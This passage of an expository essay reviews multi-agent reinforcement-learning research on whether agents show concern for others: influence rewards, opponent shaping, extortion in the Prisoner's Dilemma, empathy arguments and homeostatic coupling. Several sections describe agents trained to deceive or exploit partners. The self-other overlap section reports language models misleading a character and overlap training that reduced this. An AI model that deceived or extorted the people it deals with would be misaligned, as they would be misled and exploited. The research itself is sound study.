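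In these games, the learner used the expert as a guide to where to go. It needed to know which way the expert was heading and whether the expert was reliable, but not how the expert was faring. When Bhoopchand and colleagues probed their agent's memory, they found a single unit that tracked whether the expert was present. That information is useful to a follower but unrelated to the expert's welfare.

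The four phases suggest a test for cases where a learner seems to look after its expert. Suppose the learner clears obstacles from the expert's path. If it stops once it can find the order alone and no longer needs to follow the expert, it was protecting a source of information. If it continues, habit and concern both remain possible explanations.

### Rewarding influence over others

A model of B can also help A change what B does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for this. Each agent's reward was

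α × reward from the game + β × influence on the others

To measure A's influence on B, the program compares B's probabilities of acting, given what A has just done, with what they would be on average over everything A might have done. Suppose A is equally likely to move or stand still. B goes right with probability 0.9 if A moves and 0.1 if A stands still, so on average B goes right half the time. If A moves, its influence is

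0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

If B acts the same way whatever A does, A's influence is zero. The calculation gives 0.53 bits whether an apple or a pit is on the right. It contains no term for B's reward or state, so influence isn't a social reward in the sense used for the first check, even though it depends on another agent.

Jaques and colleagues tried the method in Cleanup and Harvest, the two dilemmas in which Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt. In both games, groups with influence-seeking agents eventually collected more apples than groups without them. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. Another agent, which couldn't see as far in that direction, learned to treat the influencer's movement as a signal that apples were nearby.

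This helped B, but incidentally. B learned to respond to A's movements because they showed where apples were, and A gained influence only if B responded. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence another without cooperating, for example by blocking its path.

They argue that messages are safer than movements. In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols, and the listeners earned reward only from the game. A listener can ignore a symbol, so it should learn to respond only to symbols that help it. The agents most influenced by messages did tend to earn more. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the message-sending part of the network only on the reward for influence.

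The argument holds only on average, and only while the listener keeps learning. If A's messages are right nine times out of ten, B does well to trust them, and A can then mislead B on the tenth occasion. An agent that values only influence has no reason to stop signaling when its signals would lead B into harm. A tester could therefore check whether A's signals serve B by putting a hazard where the apples usually appear and seeing whether A still makes the movement that sends B there.

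In a third experiment, each agent had its own network for predicting every other agent's actions, and used those predictions to work out its influence on them. These agents learned models of others specifically to affect them, and their training did not distinguish good effects from bad ones.

### Shaping what a partner learns

If B is still learning, A can go further and influence what B will become. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this known as LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its return against B's current policy. A LOLA learner improves the return it would get after B's next learning step:

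V(A) after B's step ≈ V(A) + Δb × (change in V(A) per unit of b)

Here V is an agent's expected return, b is a number that describes B's policy, and Δb is the step B will take to increase its own return. That step is η × (change in V(B) per unit of b), where η is B's learning rate. A can't set b, but it can change its own policy so that B's step moves b in a direction that increases A's return.

For example, suppose A and B meet repeatedly, and each can pay 1 point to give the other 3. B helps with probability b. A returns B's help with probability a and never helps after a refusal. Their average returns per round are

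V(A) = 3b − ab

V(B) = 3ab − b

Raising a lowers A's return by b for each unit, so an ordinary learner gradually stops returning help. Once a falls below one third, B loses by helping and stops too. A LOLA learner also takes account of B's next step, which is η × (3a − 1). Raising a by one unit increases that step by 3η, and each unit of b is worth 3 − a to A. The total push on a is therefore

−b + 3η × (3 − a)

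(Like the calculation by Foerster and colleagues, this one leaves out the smaller effect of a on b's value to A.) With a and b both at 0.5 and η at 0.1, the first part is −0.5 and the second is 0.75. A learns to return more help, and B learns that helping increases its own reward.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of about −2 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat and so cooperated. Each agent did better by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, and in a tournament against other learning methods, LOLA had the highest average return in this game. Foerster and colleagues also ran LOLA with an estimate of the partner's policy based only on the partner's behaviour. They say their agents learn to "cooperate out of self-interest".

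In this method, A's learning rule uses B's return, V(B), only to forecast how B will change. Someone auditing the code for social rewards could easily mistake V(B) for one. If B stops learning, η is 0 and V(B) drops out of the calculation, however well or badly B is doing, whereas a term that gave weight to B's welfare would remain.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes some of LOLA's failures to agents that try to "enforce compliance" by pressing ahead and assuming the other will give way. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape a partner that isn't trying to shape it. According to *LOQA* (2024), the first paper combines LOLA with a more stable method, and the second makes the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Both changes are meant to make learning more reliable, and they leave the agents' objectives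 the same.

### Reciprocity with a theory of mind

Some agents use their model of others to decide whose welfare should count. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, call theirs the Bayesian Reciprocator. With one partner, it chooses the action that maximises

U(A) = R(A) + p × R(B)

where R is each player's payoff and p is A's probability that B has the same kind of utility function as A. The welfare weight is therefore a belief about B's character. The designers put B's payoff into the formula themselves, so the agent can't show that concern emerges from self-interest. The interesting part is how p changes.

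Suppose again that each player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. A gives only if 3p is more than 1, so p must be above one third. A starts with a 50% belief that B is a reciprocator, 25% that B is an altruist who counts everyone's payoff equally, and 25% that B is selfish. Players carry out the action they intend 95% of the time. The table applies Bayes' rule to three short histories.

| What A has seen | B is a reciprocator | B is an altruist | B is selfish | Does A give next? |
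|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gives on the first turn | 65.5% | 32.8% | 1.7% | Yes |
| B refuses on the first turn | 9.1% | 4.5% | 86.4% | No |
| A refuses by accident, then B gives anyway | 9.1% | 86.4% | 4.5% | No |

In the last row, B was generous to A just after A had refused to help it. If B were a reciprocator, it would have seen A as selfish and not been generous. A concludes that B is probably an altruist, and A's weight on B's payoff falls to 0.09, the same as for a partner that had refused to help. This inference takes a fairly sophisticated theory of mind, since A has to consider what B believed about A.

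Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in randomly generated games, so no two decisions had the same payoffs. They simulated populations of ten players, who tended to copy the types that had earned the most for themselves. When each pair met only once or twice, selfish players took over. With three or more meetings, reciprocators became the most common type, and the population earned more. With nine meetings, reciprocators still beat selfish players when almost 30% of actions went wrong. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they did better than tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies across most of the conditions tested.

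Reciprocators usually identified selfish partners within a few rounds and stopped giving to them. They took longer to identify altruists, because altruists and reciprocators both begin by cooperating. They did so faster when players could watch each other's dealings, since only an altruist keeps helping players already known to be selfish. Once a reciprocator is sure that a partner is an altruist, its formula gives that partner almost no weight. How much altruists lose in practice depends on how often reciprocators become sure.

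Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe their agent as a "parochial cooperator". Unlike an agent that helps only to get something back, it doesn't plan for repayment, so it would give to a trusted partner even in the last round, when it can gain nothing by giving. By the definition used here, that is concern, but for very few recipients. The agent excludes beings that help everyone and, if it takes their inaction for selfishness, beings that can't help anyone.

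### Cooperation from mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents cooperated even though each was rewarded only for its own points. They played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Each player therefore gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 2.

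Each agent played half its training games with another learning agent and half with a simple program that had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random for each program. They didn't tell the agent which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves. The agents were recurrent networks that did this *in context*, meaning that they adapted during a game through changes in their hidden state while their weights stayed the same.

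With two different learning methods, the agents came to cooperate with one another. In one comparison, the researchers described each simple program to the agent at the start of the game and marked the other learners as learners. In another, they removed the simple programs from training. Both times the agents collapsed into mutual defection. It may seem odd that knowing more about a partner should make an agent less cooperative, but Weis and colleagues explain it in three steps:

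- An agent that has to identify its partner learns to adapt within a game, moving toward whatever earns it most against that partner.
- This makes it exploitable. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned extortion. It rewarded the frozen agent just enough to keep it cooperating and took the larger share. With one of the learning methods the extorter averaged about 1.25 points a round, more than mutual cooperation would have earned it.
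- When two extorters met, each tried to push the other toward cooperation, and both moved that way. With the same method, some of these pairs later fell back into defection.

An agent that is told who it is facing doesn't need to adapt during the game, so an extorter has nothing to exploit and the process never starts.

The agents' treatment of the simple programs is more revealing than their cooperation. Partway through training, agents that had identified a partner as a fixed program unlike tit-for-tat defected against it at a high rate. The best response to a program that always cooperates is to defect in every round, for 2 points instead of 1, and the best response to a program that always defects is the same. The agents had learned to cooperate with partners whose behaviour they could change, and a partner's generosity alone did not lead them to cooperate.

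### The exploitable-partner test

Accurate inference about a partner can serve almost any goal. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share one reward. The agent predicts a new partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, then switches to whichever of its trained policies best suits that kind of partner. It coordinated better than an agent that used a single policy with everyone. In a competitive version of the game, an agent could use the same predictions to choose the policy that most hinders the other player.

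Cooperation isn't even good evidence that an agent has a model, as the wolves in Wolfpack showed. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about very simple machines that follow fixed rules.

A more informative test compares how an agent treats several partners, including one it can exploit safely. The table uses the game in which each player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3, played over many rounds by an agent that has had time to learn what its partner does.

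| The agent | Partner always helps | Partner never helps | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own return | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| Plays tit-for-tat itself | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Helps, until sure that the partner is an altruist | Refuses | Helps, if it takes the partner for a reciprocator |
| Has a welfare weight above one third | Helps | Helps | Helps |

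An agent that helps the tit-for-tat player but refuses to help the partner that always helps has learned that the first responds to how it is treated and the second doesn't. It has shown no sign of concern, because it helps only when helping brings something back. An agent that exploits everyone may have failed to learn that some partners retaliate.

Refusing to give up 1 so that a partner gets 3 implies a welfare weight below one third, but not necessarily zero. In the game that Weis and colleagues used, giving up 1 gets the partner only 2, so the threshold rises to one half. Someone who cared about others nearly half as much as about themselves would therefore exploit the generous partner too.

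It also matters whether the agent could tell how its partner was doing. Weis and colleagues gave their agents both players' last moves and the agent's own reward, but not the partner's reward. Nothing the agents observed showed whether the partner gained or lost, so they could hardly have learned to care about it. Their behaviour is good evidence that this kind of training produces cooperation without concern, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could see harm to its partner.

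Helping the exploitable partner doesn't prove concern either, because tit-for-tat also helps a partner that always helps, as does an agent with a fixed habit of cooperating. The partner that never helps separates tit-for-tat from concern, but an agent that cares about this partner might still refuse to help it, in order to teach it to cooperate. The tester can remove that reason by making the decision the last one in the game and letting the agent know. The tests of costly help cover how to calculate whether expected repayment could explain the help in earlier rounds.

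A sharper test uses two partners that always help and never retaliate, one well fed and the other starving. The agent can see which is which, and both offer it the same opportunities, so it has no reason to treat them differently if it uses its model of them only to learn, influence or trade.

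## Fourth check: whether another's need moves the agent by itself

Suppose the agent feeds the starving partner and leaves the well-fed one alone. The partner's hunger has then affected the agent's choice without affecting its reward, but a tester still has to find out why. The designers may have built in this influence, or the agent may have learned from its own meals that hunger is bad and applied this to someone else's hunger. In the second case, concern would have grown out of selfish training, and it is still disputed whether that can happen and last.

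### Empathy as a generalisation from oneself

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy arises by default in minds with a certain architecture, so evolution didn't have to add it as a special ability. His argument has four premises:

1. An agent can't experience the reward for every situation it might meet or imagine. It has to learn a *reward model*, which predicts reward from the agent's internal description of a situation.
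2. The description comes from a world model, which learns separately, by predicting what the agent will observe. A good world model uses much of the same internal activity for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", because two complete sets of concepts would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.
3. Reward models generalise smoothly, so similar descriptions get similar predictions.
4. The agent chooses actions by their predicted reward.

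If all four hold, an agent that has learned only from its own pain will also predict something bad when it sees another in pain, and will try to prevent it. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and describes it as a misgeneralisation, because the other's pain never lowered the agent's reward.

A toy example shows how large such an error could be. Suppose three features describe a meal: "someone is eating", "it is me" and "it is B". A's reward model predicts reward by adding up the weights of the features that are on. All weights start at zero, and each of A's own meals brings a reward of 10. The first two features are on at those meals, so training raises their weights equally, to 5 each. When A first sees B eat, the first and third features are on, and the model predicts 5 + 0 = 5. That is half the reward it predicts for A's own meals, though B's meals have never brought A any reward.

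Millidge expects this kind of empathy to vary by degrees and to be strongest toward beings that resemble the agent. He also expects it to be common among mammals, and cites rats that won't pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. That behaviour fits his theory about as well as it fits the rival theory, in which evolution added empathy for its social benefits. His theory also predicts that concern fades as others become less like the agent, so the concern would not be inclusive. Millidge mentions that an AI system running in a data centre may represent its own states very differently from a human's.

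### Why the mistake may not last

One objection is that training will correct the error. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) illustrates this with tofu and feta. They look alike and people eat both with a fork, but nobody who has tasted both likes feta just because they like tofu. The two foods have different consequences, so a useful world model has to represent them differently, and the reward model then learns a separate value for each. Byrnes argues that "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" differ at least as much, because only the first makes me less hungry.

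In the toy version, A predicted a reward of 5 from B's meal and received 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, one correction lowers the weight on "someone is eating" to 3.75 and the weight on "it is B" to −1.25, so A predicts 2.5 from B's next meal. As both go on eating, the weights settle at about 3.3 for "someone is eating", 6.7 for "it is me" and −3.3 for "it is B". A then predicts 10 from its own meals again and 0 from B's.

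The shared feature has kept some of its weight, but the feature for B cancels it. Byrnes likewise expects the overlap in meaning to be stable, because thinking about anyone's tofu uses the concept of tofu, while the overlap in motivation "doesn't even last five minutes". So a tester whose probe finds the same activity for A's hunger and B's hunger learns little about whether B's hunger moves A.

The toy model also suggests where some spillover might remain. If a stranger, C, sits down to eat, only the "someone is eating" feature is on, and the model predicts 3.3. It will keep predicting a nonzero value until A has seen C eat a few times. But a network with a general feature for "it is not me" would get C right immediately, because it had already learned from B. Whether a real network learns such a feature probably depends on how many others it encountered in training.

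Millidge accepts much of the objection. In replies to readers, he agrees that strong optimisation would eliminate the effect and says that people lose some of their empathy through repeated exposure. He thinks the brain may intercept the signal and attach its own reward, such as a positive one when a friend is happy and a negative one when an enemy is. For AI systems, he proposes the spillover only as a starting point that designers could strengthen by further training. Byrnes also believes that people have evolved mechanisms for sympathy, and his later essay *Social drives 1* treats human social motives as innate drives in the brain's reward function. The two are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and neither expects spillover to survive heavy training on the agent's own reward unless something protects it.

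It is less clear how much training is needed to remove this spillover. Byrnes gives the example of tensing one's stomach on seeing someone else get punched there. If there is even a 2% chance that the blow is coming one's own way, tensing is worth the 49 false alarms for each real blow, so a sensible learner corrects such errors only weakly. Spillover that barely reduces the agent's reward might last for the same reason. A commenter suggested that it might also last in an environment where others' welfare predicts one's own, as it does for young animals that depend on a group. There the prediction is correct, so training preserves it. Byrnes replied that people readily drop childhood habits once their situation changes. One can measure how long the response lasts in a trained agent by cutting the link between B's welfare and A's reward, then counting the episodes of further training before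 A stops responding to B's need.

The limited evidence from trained agents leans toward Byrnes's view. The agents that Jiang and colleagues trained to coordinate their pokes had learned to tell "good for us" from "good for the partner", since a partner's poke raised an agent's reward estimate only when the agent itself could benefit. But training had rewarded or penalised these agents at every step, and one would least expect a spillover to last under such training.

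### Agents with a body to look after

The best-known experiments on this check connect the partner's need to the agent by design. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent an energy level to keep near a preferred value, its set point. The agent's *drive* measures how bad its current level is, and its reward at each step is proportional to how far the drive has fallen since the previous step.

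*Coupling* is a design in which another agent's need enters the agent's own need or drive. Yoshida and Man used

D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

with w set at 0.5. They modelled their simplest task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. A "possessor" has food and a "partner" has none. At each step the possessor either eats or passes the food, and whoever gets it becomes fed. A fed agent that gets no food becomes hungry with probability 0.1, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. If either agent goes hungry for ten steps in a row, the episode ends. Only the possessor learns.

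The researchers compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each.

| Condition | Possessor sees partner's energy | Partner's drive enters its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was hungry |

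Seeing the partner's hunger made no difference on its own, and pairs in the first two conditions died early. With coupling, both agents lived much longer. The possessor that could also see its partner's hunger chose better moments to help, as one would hope of an agent that both knows about its partner's need and cares about it.

### Working out one choice

The drive in this task is −ln P, where P is 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. That makes the drive about 0.05 when fed and 3.0 when hungry. Take a fed possessor facing a hungry partner, and look one step ahead. If the possessor eats, it stays fed and the partner stays hungry, so the total drive is

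0.05 + 3.0w

If it passes the food, the partner becomes fed, but the possessor now has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. Its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.345, and the total is

0.345 + 0.05w

Passing gives the lower total drive when 2.95w exceeds 0.295, or when w is above 0.1. At the 0.5 that Yoshida and Man chose, eating leaves a total drive of 1.55 and passing leaves 0.37. The other starting states have very different thresholds.

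| Possessor | Partner | Possessor's expected loss from passing | Partner's expected gain | Passes if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0.295 | 2.95 | 0.1 |
| Fed | Fed | 0.295 | 0.295 | 1 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.95 | 2.95 | 1 |
| Hungry | Fed | 2.95 | 0.295 | 10 |

An agent that looked one step ahead with w = 0.5 would pass food only when it was fed and its partner was hungry. Someone who saw that pattern without knowing w could infer that w was between 0.1 and 1.

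The same arithmetic explains the affective condition. A fed possessor that can't see its partner's energy should pass food whenever it puts the chance that its partner is hungry above 11%. A fed partner that gets no food for two steps has a 19% chance of being hungry, so the possessor has to keep passing food as a precaution. It does this because it can't observe its partner's need, not because it is insensitive to it.

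An agent that plans further ahead needs even less concern for its partner. If the possessor passes food whenever its partner is hungry and it is not, and eats otherwise, then in the long run it is hungry in 1 step out of 110 and its partner in 1 step out of 11. If it never passes food, its partner stays hungry permanently. Ignoring discounting and the rule that ends the episode, the helpful policy is better for any w above 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that a weight of 0.5 is more than enough for this task, but not that the task requires a weight close to 0.5.

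### Larger tasks, and reading the partner's face

Yoshida and Man repeated the comparison in two larger environments, again with 20 runs per condition. The grid task is a row of five squares, with food at the right end and the immobile partner at the left. To feed the partner, the possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The drive is the square of the energy level, and the episode ends if either agent's level leaves the range from −1 to 1.

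In the two-dimensional task, both agents can move freely and collect, eat and pass food. Each agent has a 0.0005 chance of an accident per step, so one occurs about every 1,000 steps. An accident drops the agent's energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. If it isn't fed, it dies about 300 steps later. In both tasks, agents learned to help only when they had coupling. In one recorded episode, an agent fetched food for its stranded partner, which could then move again.

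It is a little surprising that agents without coupling did not rescue each other in the two-dimensional task, where either might be the next to need help and a rescued agent could later return the favour. But accidents are rare and the discount factor was 0.99, so a favour returned 1,000 steps later is discounted to almost nothing (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004).

In the experiments so far, the simulator supplied the partner's energy directly to the possessor or its drive. In a further experiment, the possessor had to infer it. Each agent displayed an "emotional expression", five numbers that a fixed random network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network, as members of one species might share facial expressions. The possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to its partner's expression. Yoshida and Man also ran versions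 with an untrained decoder. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the grid task, averaged over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Saw partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Saw partner's decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
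| Coupling, and saw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, and saw decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the partners of possessors without coupling survived about as long as they would have if completely neglected. The benefit of adding sight to coupling is less certain, because the intervals for 2,147 and 2,812 overlap.

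In the right-hand column, where the decoder is untrained, partners often lived longer even though the number that enters the possessor's drive does not measure the partner's energy. The researchers did not expect this and do not explain it. One likely reason is that even a random decoder's output changes with the partner's energy, so in some runs feeding the partner happened to move that output in the direction that reduced the possessor's drive. If so, the partner's survival was a by-product of the possessor regulating a number. A possessor with a trained decoder also regulates a number, but one that tracks the partner's need.

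That number can be wrong outside the pair. The decoder relies on others showing hunger the way the possessor does, so it would be inaccurate for a being with a different face, much as Empathic Deep Q-Learning would be for a dog. The coupling also includes only one partner, so these results provide no evidence about a third agent.

### A smaller agent that one can take apart

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, looked for the same contrast in an agent simple enough to inspect completely. The agent doesn't learn, and Sanyal wrote its controller by hand. It plans by simulating action sequences and scoring each one by its own predicted internal state. That state includes "valence" and "arousal" (stand-ins for how good and how agitated the agent feels) and an error that measures distress, which is the agent's own energy shortfall plus λ times its partner's.

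In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. The agent can eat the food, pass it to its partner or do nothing. The task is small enough that Sanyal could calculate exactly where the choice changes. The agent eats when λ is below about 0.91 and passes the food when λ is above that. Eating leaves the agent with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19, while passing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44, so by passing the agent gives up about as much energy as its partner gains.

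The threshold is so much higher than 0.1 mainly because the two tasks differ in how much an agent must risk to help and how much help it can give. In Yoshida and Man's version, a fed possessor can give a great deal at little risk to itself. Comparing λ = 0.91 with w = 0.5 therefore doesn't show which agent is more caring.

Sanyal also breaks the score down. At λ = 0.95, passing scores 0.077 higher than eating. Arousal adds 0.208 to that difference, while valence subtracts 0.100 and the distress error subtracts 0.031, so those two still favour eating. Arousal favours passing by 0.150 even without coupling. The coupling does flip the decision, since without it passing scores 0.400 lower than eating, but the exact switching point depends on how much weight the designer gave to staying calm.

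The longer task takes place in a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in the middle, where the agent starts. The agent plans 10 steps ahead in an 18-step episode. Without coupling, it fetches the food, eats it and then does nothing while its partner's energy falls, even when it is given the partner's energy level. With coupling, it carries the food past the hazard and gives it to the partner at step 9. The agent ends with an energy of 0.605 instead of 0.745, and the partner ends with 0.27 instead of 0.02. Because 0.27 is still low, "rescue" overstates the result.

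Sanyal then lesioned the agent. A sham lesion, which goes through the procedure but removes nothing, left the helping intact. Switching off the coupling ended the helping in both tasks, as did feeding the coupling an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so the loss of helping must come from the coupling. The false signal is the more useful lesion for a tester because it shows that the agent's help depends on the information about its partner's need rather than merely on having an extra source of distress.

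The helping also depended on metabolic load, which sets how fast the agents use energy and how much food restores. Sanyal varied λ from 0 to 1 at three levels of load. At low load, the agent helped at every λ from 0.25 up. At medium and high load it never helped, even at λ = 1. An agent can therefore give its partner's need as much weight as its own and still not help, because the rescue takes too long or uses too much energy. A tester who saw only the high-load runs would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't care.

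Everything in these tasks is deterministic. Sanyal ran each condition under 64 random seeds and got identical results every time, so a help rate of 100% is one outcome repeated 64 times and doesn't measure reliability.

### What these experiments leave untested

Both studies show that coupling can produce help, and that in their set-ups observation alone doesn't. The negative result is very weak evidence against Millidge.

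With λ at 0, observing its partner could not have led Sanyal's agent to help, because nothing connects the partner's energy to the score used to choose actions. Sanyal states this explicitly. The agent also has no learned reward model that could generalise.

Yoshida and Man did train their agents, but they point out that in the food-sharing task, eating is always the best choice for an agent that has the food and whose reward depends only on its own drive. Passing the food risks hunger and brings the agent nothing. Any tendency to feed the partner would have lowered the agent's reward, so training would have removed that tendency.

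Spillover has a better chance of appearing in the grid task. One meal covers about 33 steps of energy use, and a trip from the food to the partner and back takes about 10. Even a selfish possessor could therefore feed its partner between its own meals at almost no loss, but none learned to. However, the partner's energy reached the network as a separate input with its own connections, and nothing pushed the network to treat that input like the one for its own energy. So Millidge's second premise, that the agent represents its own state and another's in much the same way, probably never held.

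A fairer test would give the agent one visual system for both bodies, so that its own hungry face in a mirror and its partner's hungry face look alike. The agent would learn a world model by prediction and be rewarded only for its own energy, and at some moments it could help its partner without losing anything. Throughout training, the experimenter would record how much reward the agent predicts when its partner eats. Byrnes expects that prediction to rise early and then fall to zero. If it stayed high, and the agent fed its partner when doing so took nothing from itself, the default argument would have its first real support from a trained agent. Millidge similarly suggests presenting an AI system with test stimuli during training to measure whom it empathises with.

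### Is coupling just a social reward?

Since Yoshida and Man's reward is proportional to the fall in total drive, it splits into two parts:

reward = β × (fall in own drive) + w × β × (fall in partner's drive)

Here β is a fixed scale. The second part depends on the partner's state, so this is a social reward. Its built-in weight is 0.5, the same as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula at α = 1/3. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the coupling as a term "in the individual's reward function". An auditor who ran the replay comparison would find it immediately. The coupled agents therefore fail the first check and don't count as evidence that concern emerges, however well they do on this fourth check.

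Sanyal denies that his coupling is a relabelled social reward. In his program, the partner's distress enters the agent's own distress before planning begins, and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. But the score still depends on the partner's shortfall, because it includes the agent's distress, which contains λ times that shortfall. Moving a term from the objective into a variable that the objective uses doesn't by itself change which action the agent chooses.

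There is still a practical difference between the two studies. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the drive is needed only to compute the reward. Once training stops, the policy acts on its inputs, and switching off the coupling would change nothing until training resumed. In Sanyal's agent, the coupling operates at every decision. The agent can therefore respond to a partner's distress in a situation it wasn't trained for, and a tester can cut the coupling and watch the help stop. The coupling also lets the agent relieve its own distress by blocking its partner's signal instead of helping.

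A coupled agent could have concern that did not emerge on its own. On Nichols's account, concern can work through the helper's own distress, so a coupled agent could qualify if its help follows the partner's need and continues when it gets nothing in return. Its designers would have built the concern in, as evolution may have done in people. Built-in concern may be enough for someone who wants to make a caring agent.

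### Training the network to treat self and other alike

Millidge suggests that designers might edit a network's internal descriptions to bring others within reach of its reward model. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried something similar. They ran a network on two matched inputs, one about itself and one about another, and trained it to make the internal activity more alike. The quantity to reduce is the mean squared difference:

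loss = average of (activity for self − activity for other)²

If two units have activity (4, 2) for the self input and (1, 2) for the other input, the loss is (3² + 0²) / 2 = 4.5. Findings from brain studies inspired the method. One is that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than others between their brain responses to their own pain and to other people's pain.

The reinforcement-learning test used a game called Physical Deception. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows blue, and it gets trapped if it reaches the other, fake one. The researchers trained a deceptive blue agent, which earned reward when red was near the fake landmark, and an honest one without that reward. The deceptive agent learned to lead red into the trap before going to the goal itself. The researchers then trained it for another 10,000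 episodes on the same reward plus the overlap loss, with a second term that kept its movements close to its earlier ones. Its behaviour became much more like the honest agent's.

The result looks less like empathy given what the two inputs were. For "self", the researchers took a moment when red was out of blue's view, and for "other", they edited that same input to put red in view. Reducing the difference between them trains blue's network to respond the same way whether or not red is there. A blue agent that ignores red will go straight to the goal, which is honest by the researchers' measure, but it would also ignore an injured red agent that needed help.

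Carauleanu and colleagues also found that overlap alone, averaged over at least 500 episodes, perfectly distinguished honest from deceptive agents. This is unsurprising if the honest agent had no reason to attend to red. But a blue agent that had learned to look after red would also respond strongly to red's presence, so this measure would probably classify it as deceptive.

The language-model test, run on models that were current in 2024, used a short story in which the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room holds a valuable object, which both want to steal, and another holds a cheap one. Bob asks where the valuable object is, and the researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the cheap one. For the overlap training, they paired sentences such as "You intend to steal the vase" and "Bob intends to steal the vase", each followed by a request to recommend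 a room to the thief. They trained the model to reduce the difference in activations between the two at a single layer, and repeated this with five random seeds per model.

| Model | Deceptive before | When asked to be honest | After overlap training | "Treasure Hunt", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100%, 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100%, 0% |
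| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6%, 0% |

Treasure Hunt tells a different story with the same temptation, and training on the burglar story did not help Mistral there. General ability fell slightly in the two larger models. The models could still tell themselves from Bob. When Bob had last seen an object somewhere other than where it was now, two of the models correctly said where he would think it was in 100% of cases, and CalmeRys did so in about 95%.

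It is less certain that greater overlap caused the change. Gemma's deception rate fell by 90 percentage points, but overlap did not increase across the first set of layers that Carauleanu and colleagues checked. They found an increase only when they measured a different set, the attention layers.

Even if overlap was the cause, the honest answers don't show that the models care about Bob. The training taught them to recommend to Bob what they would recommend to themselves, which in this story is the room with the valuable object. But that may not be what is best for Bob. If the valuable vase were rigged with an alarm that would get him caught, a model that cared about Bob would warn him. If he were looking for the cheap object because it was his grandmother's, the model would send him to that one. A model that answers for Bob as it would for itself might do neither. Telling Bob, a burglar,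 the truth also does nothing for the owner of the house, whose welfare is at stake too and who never appears in the training pairs.

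## Fifth check: costly help, and how far it extends

If another's need affects what an agent does, a tester can then measure how much of its own reward the agent will give up to meet that need, and for whom. Psychologists and biologists have run such tests on people, rats and chimpanzees. The objections to those experiments are at least as useful to a tester as the results, because most of the objections also apply to trained agents.

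### Helping when it is easy to leave

Nichols's argument against emotional contagion drew on Daniel Batson's escape experiments. *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981) describes two of them. In one, 44 female students each watched another student apparently receiving electric shocks, and could then offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. Students in the difficult-escape groups would have to keep watching if they refused, while those in the easy-escape groups could leave. The researchers raised or lowered empathy by describing the victim as similar or dissimilar to the student. The table gives the share of each group of 11 that offered to take the shocks.

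| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
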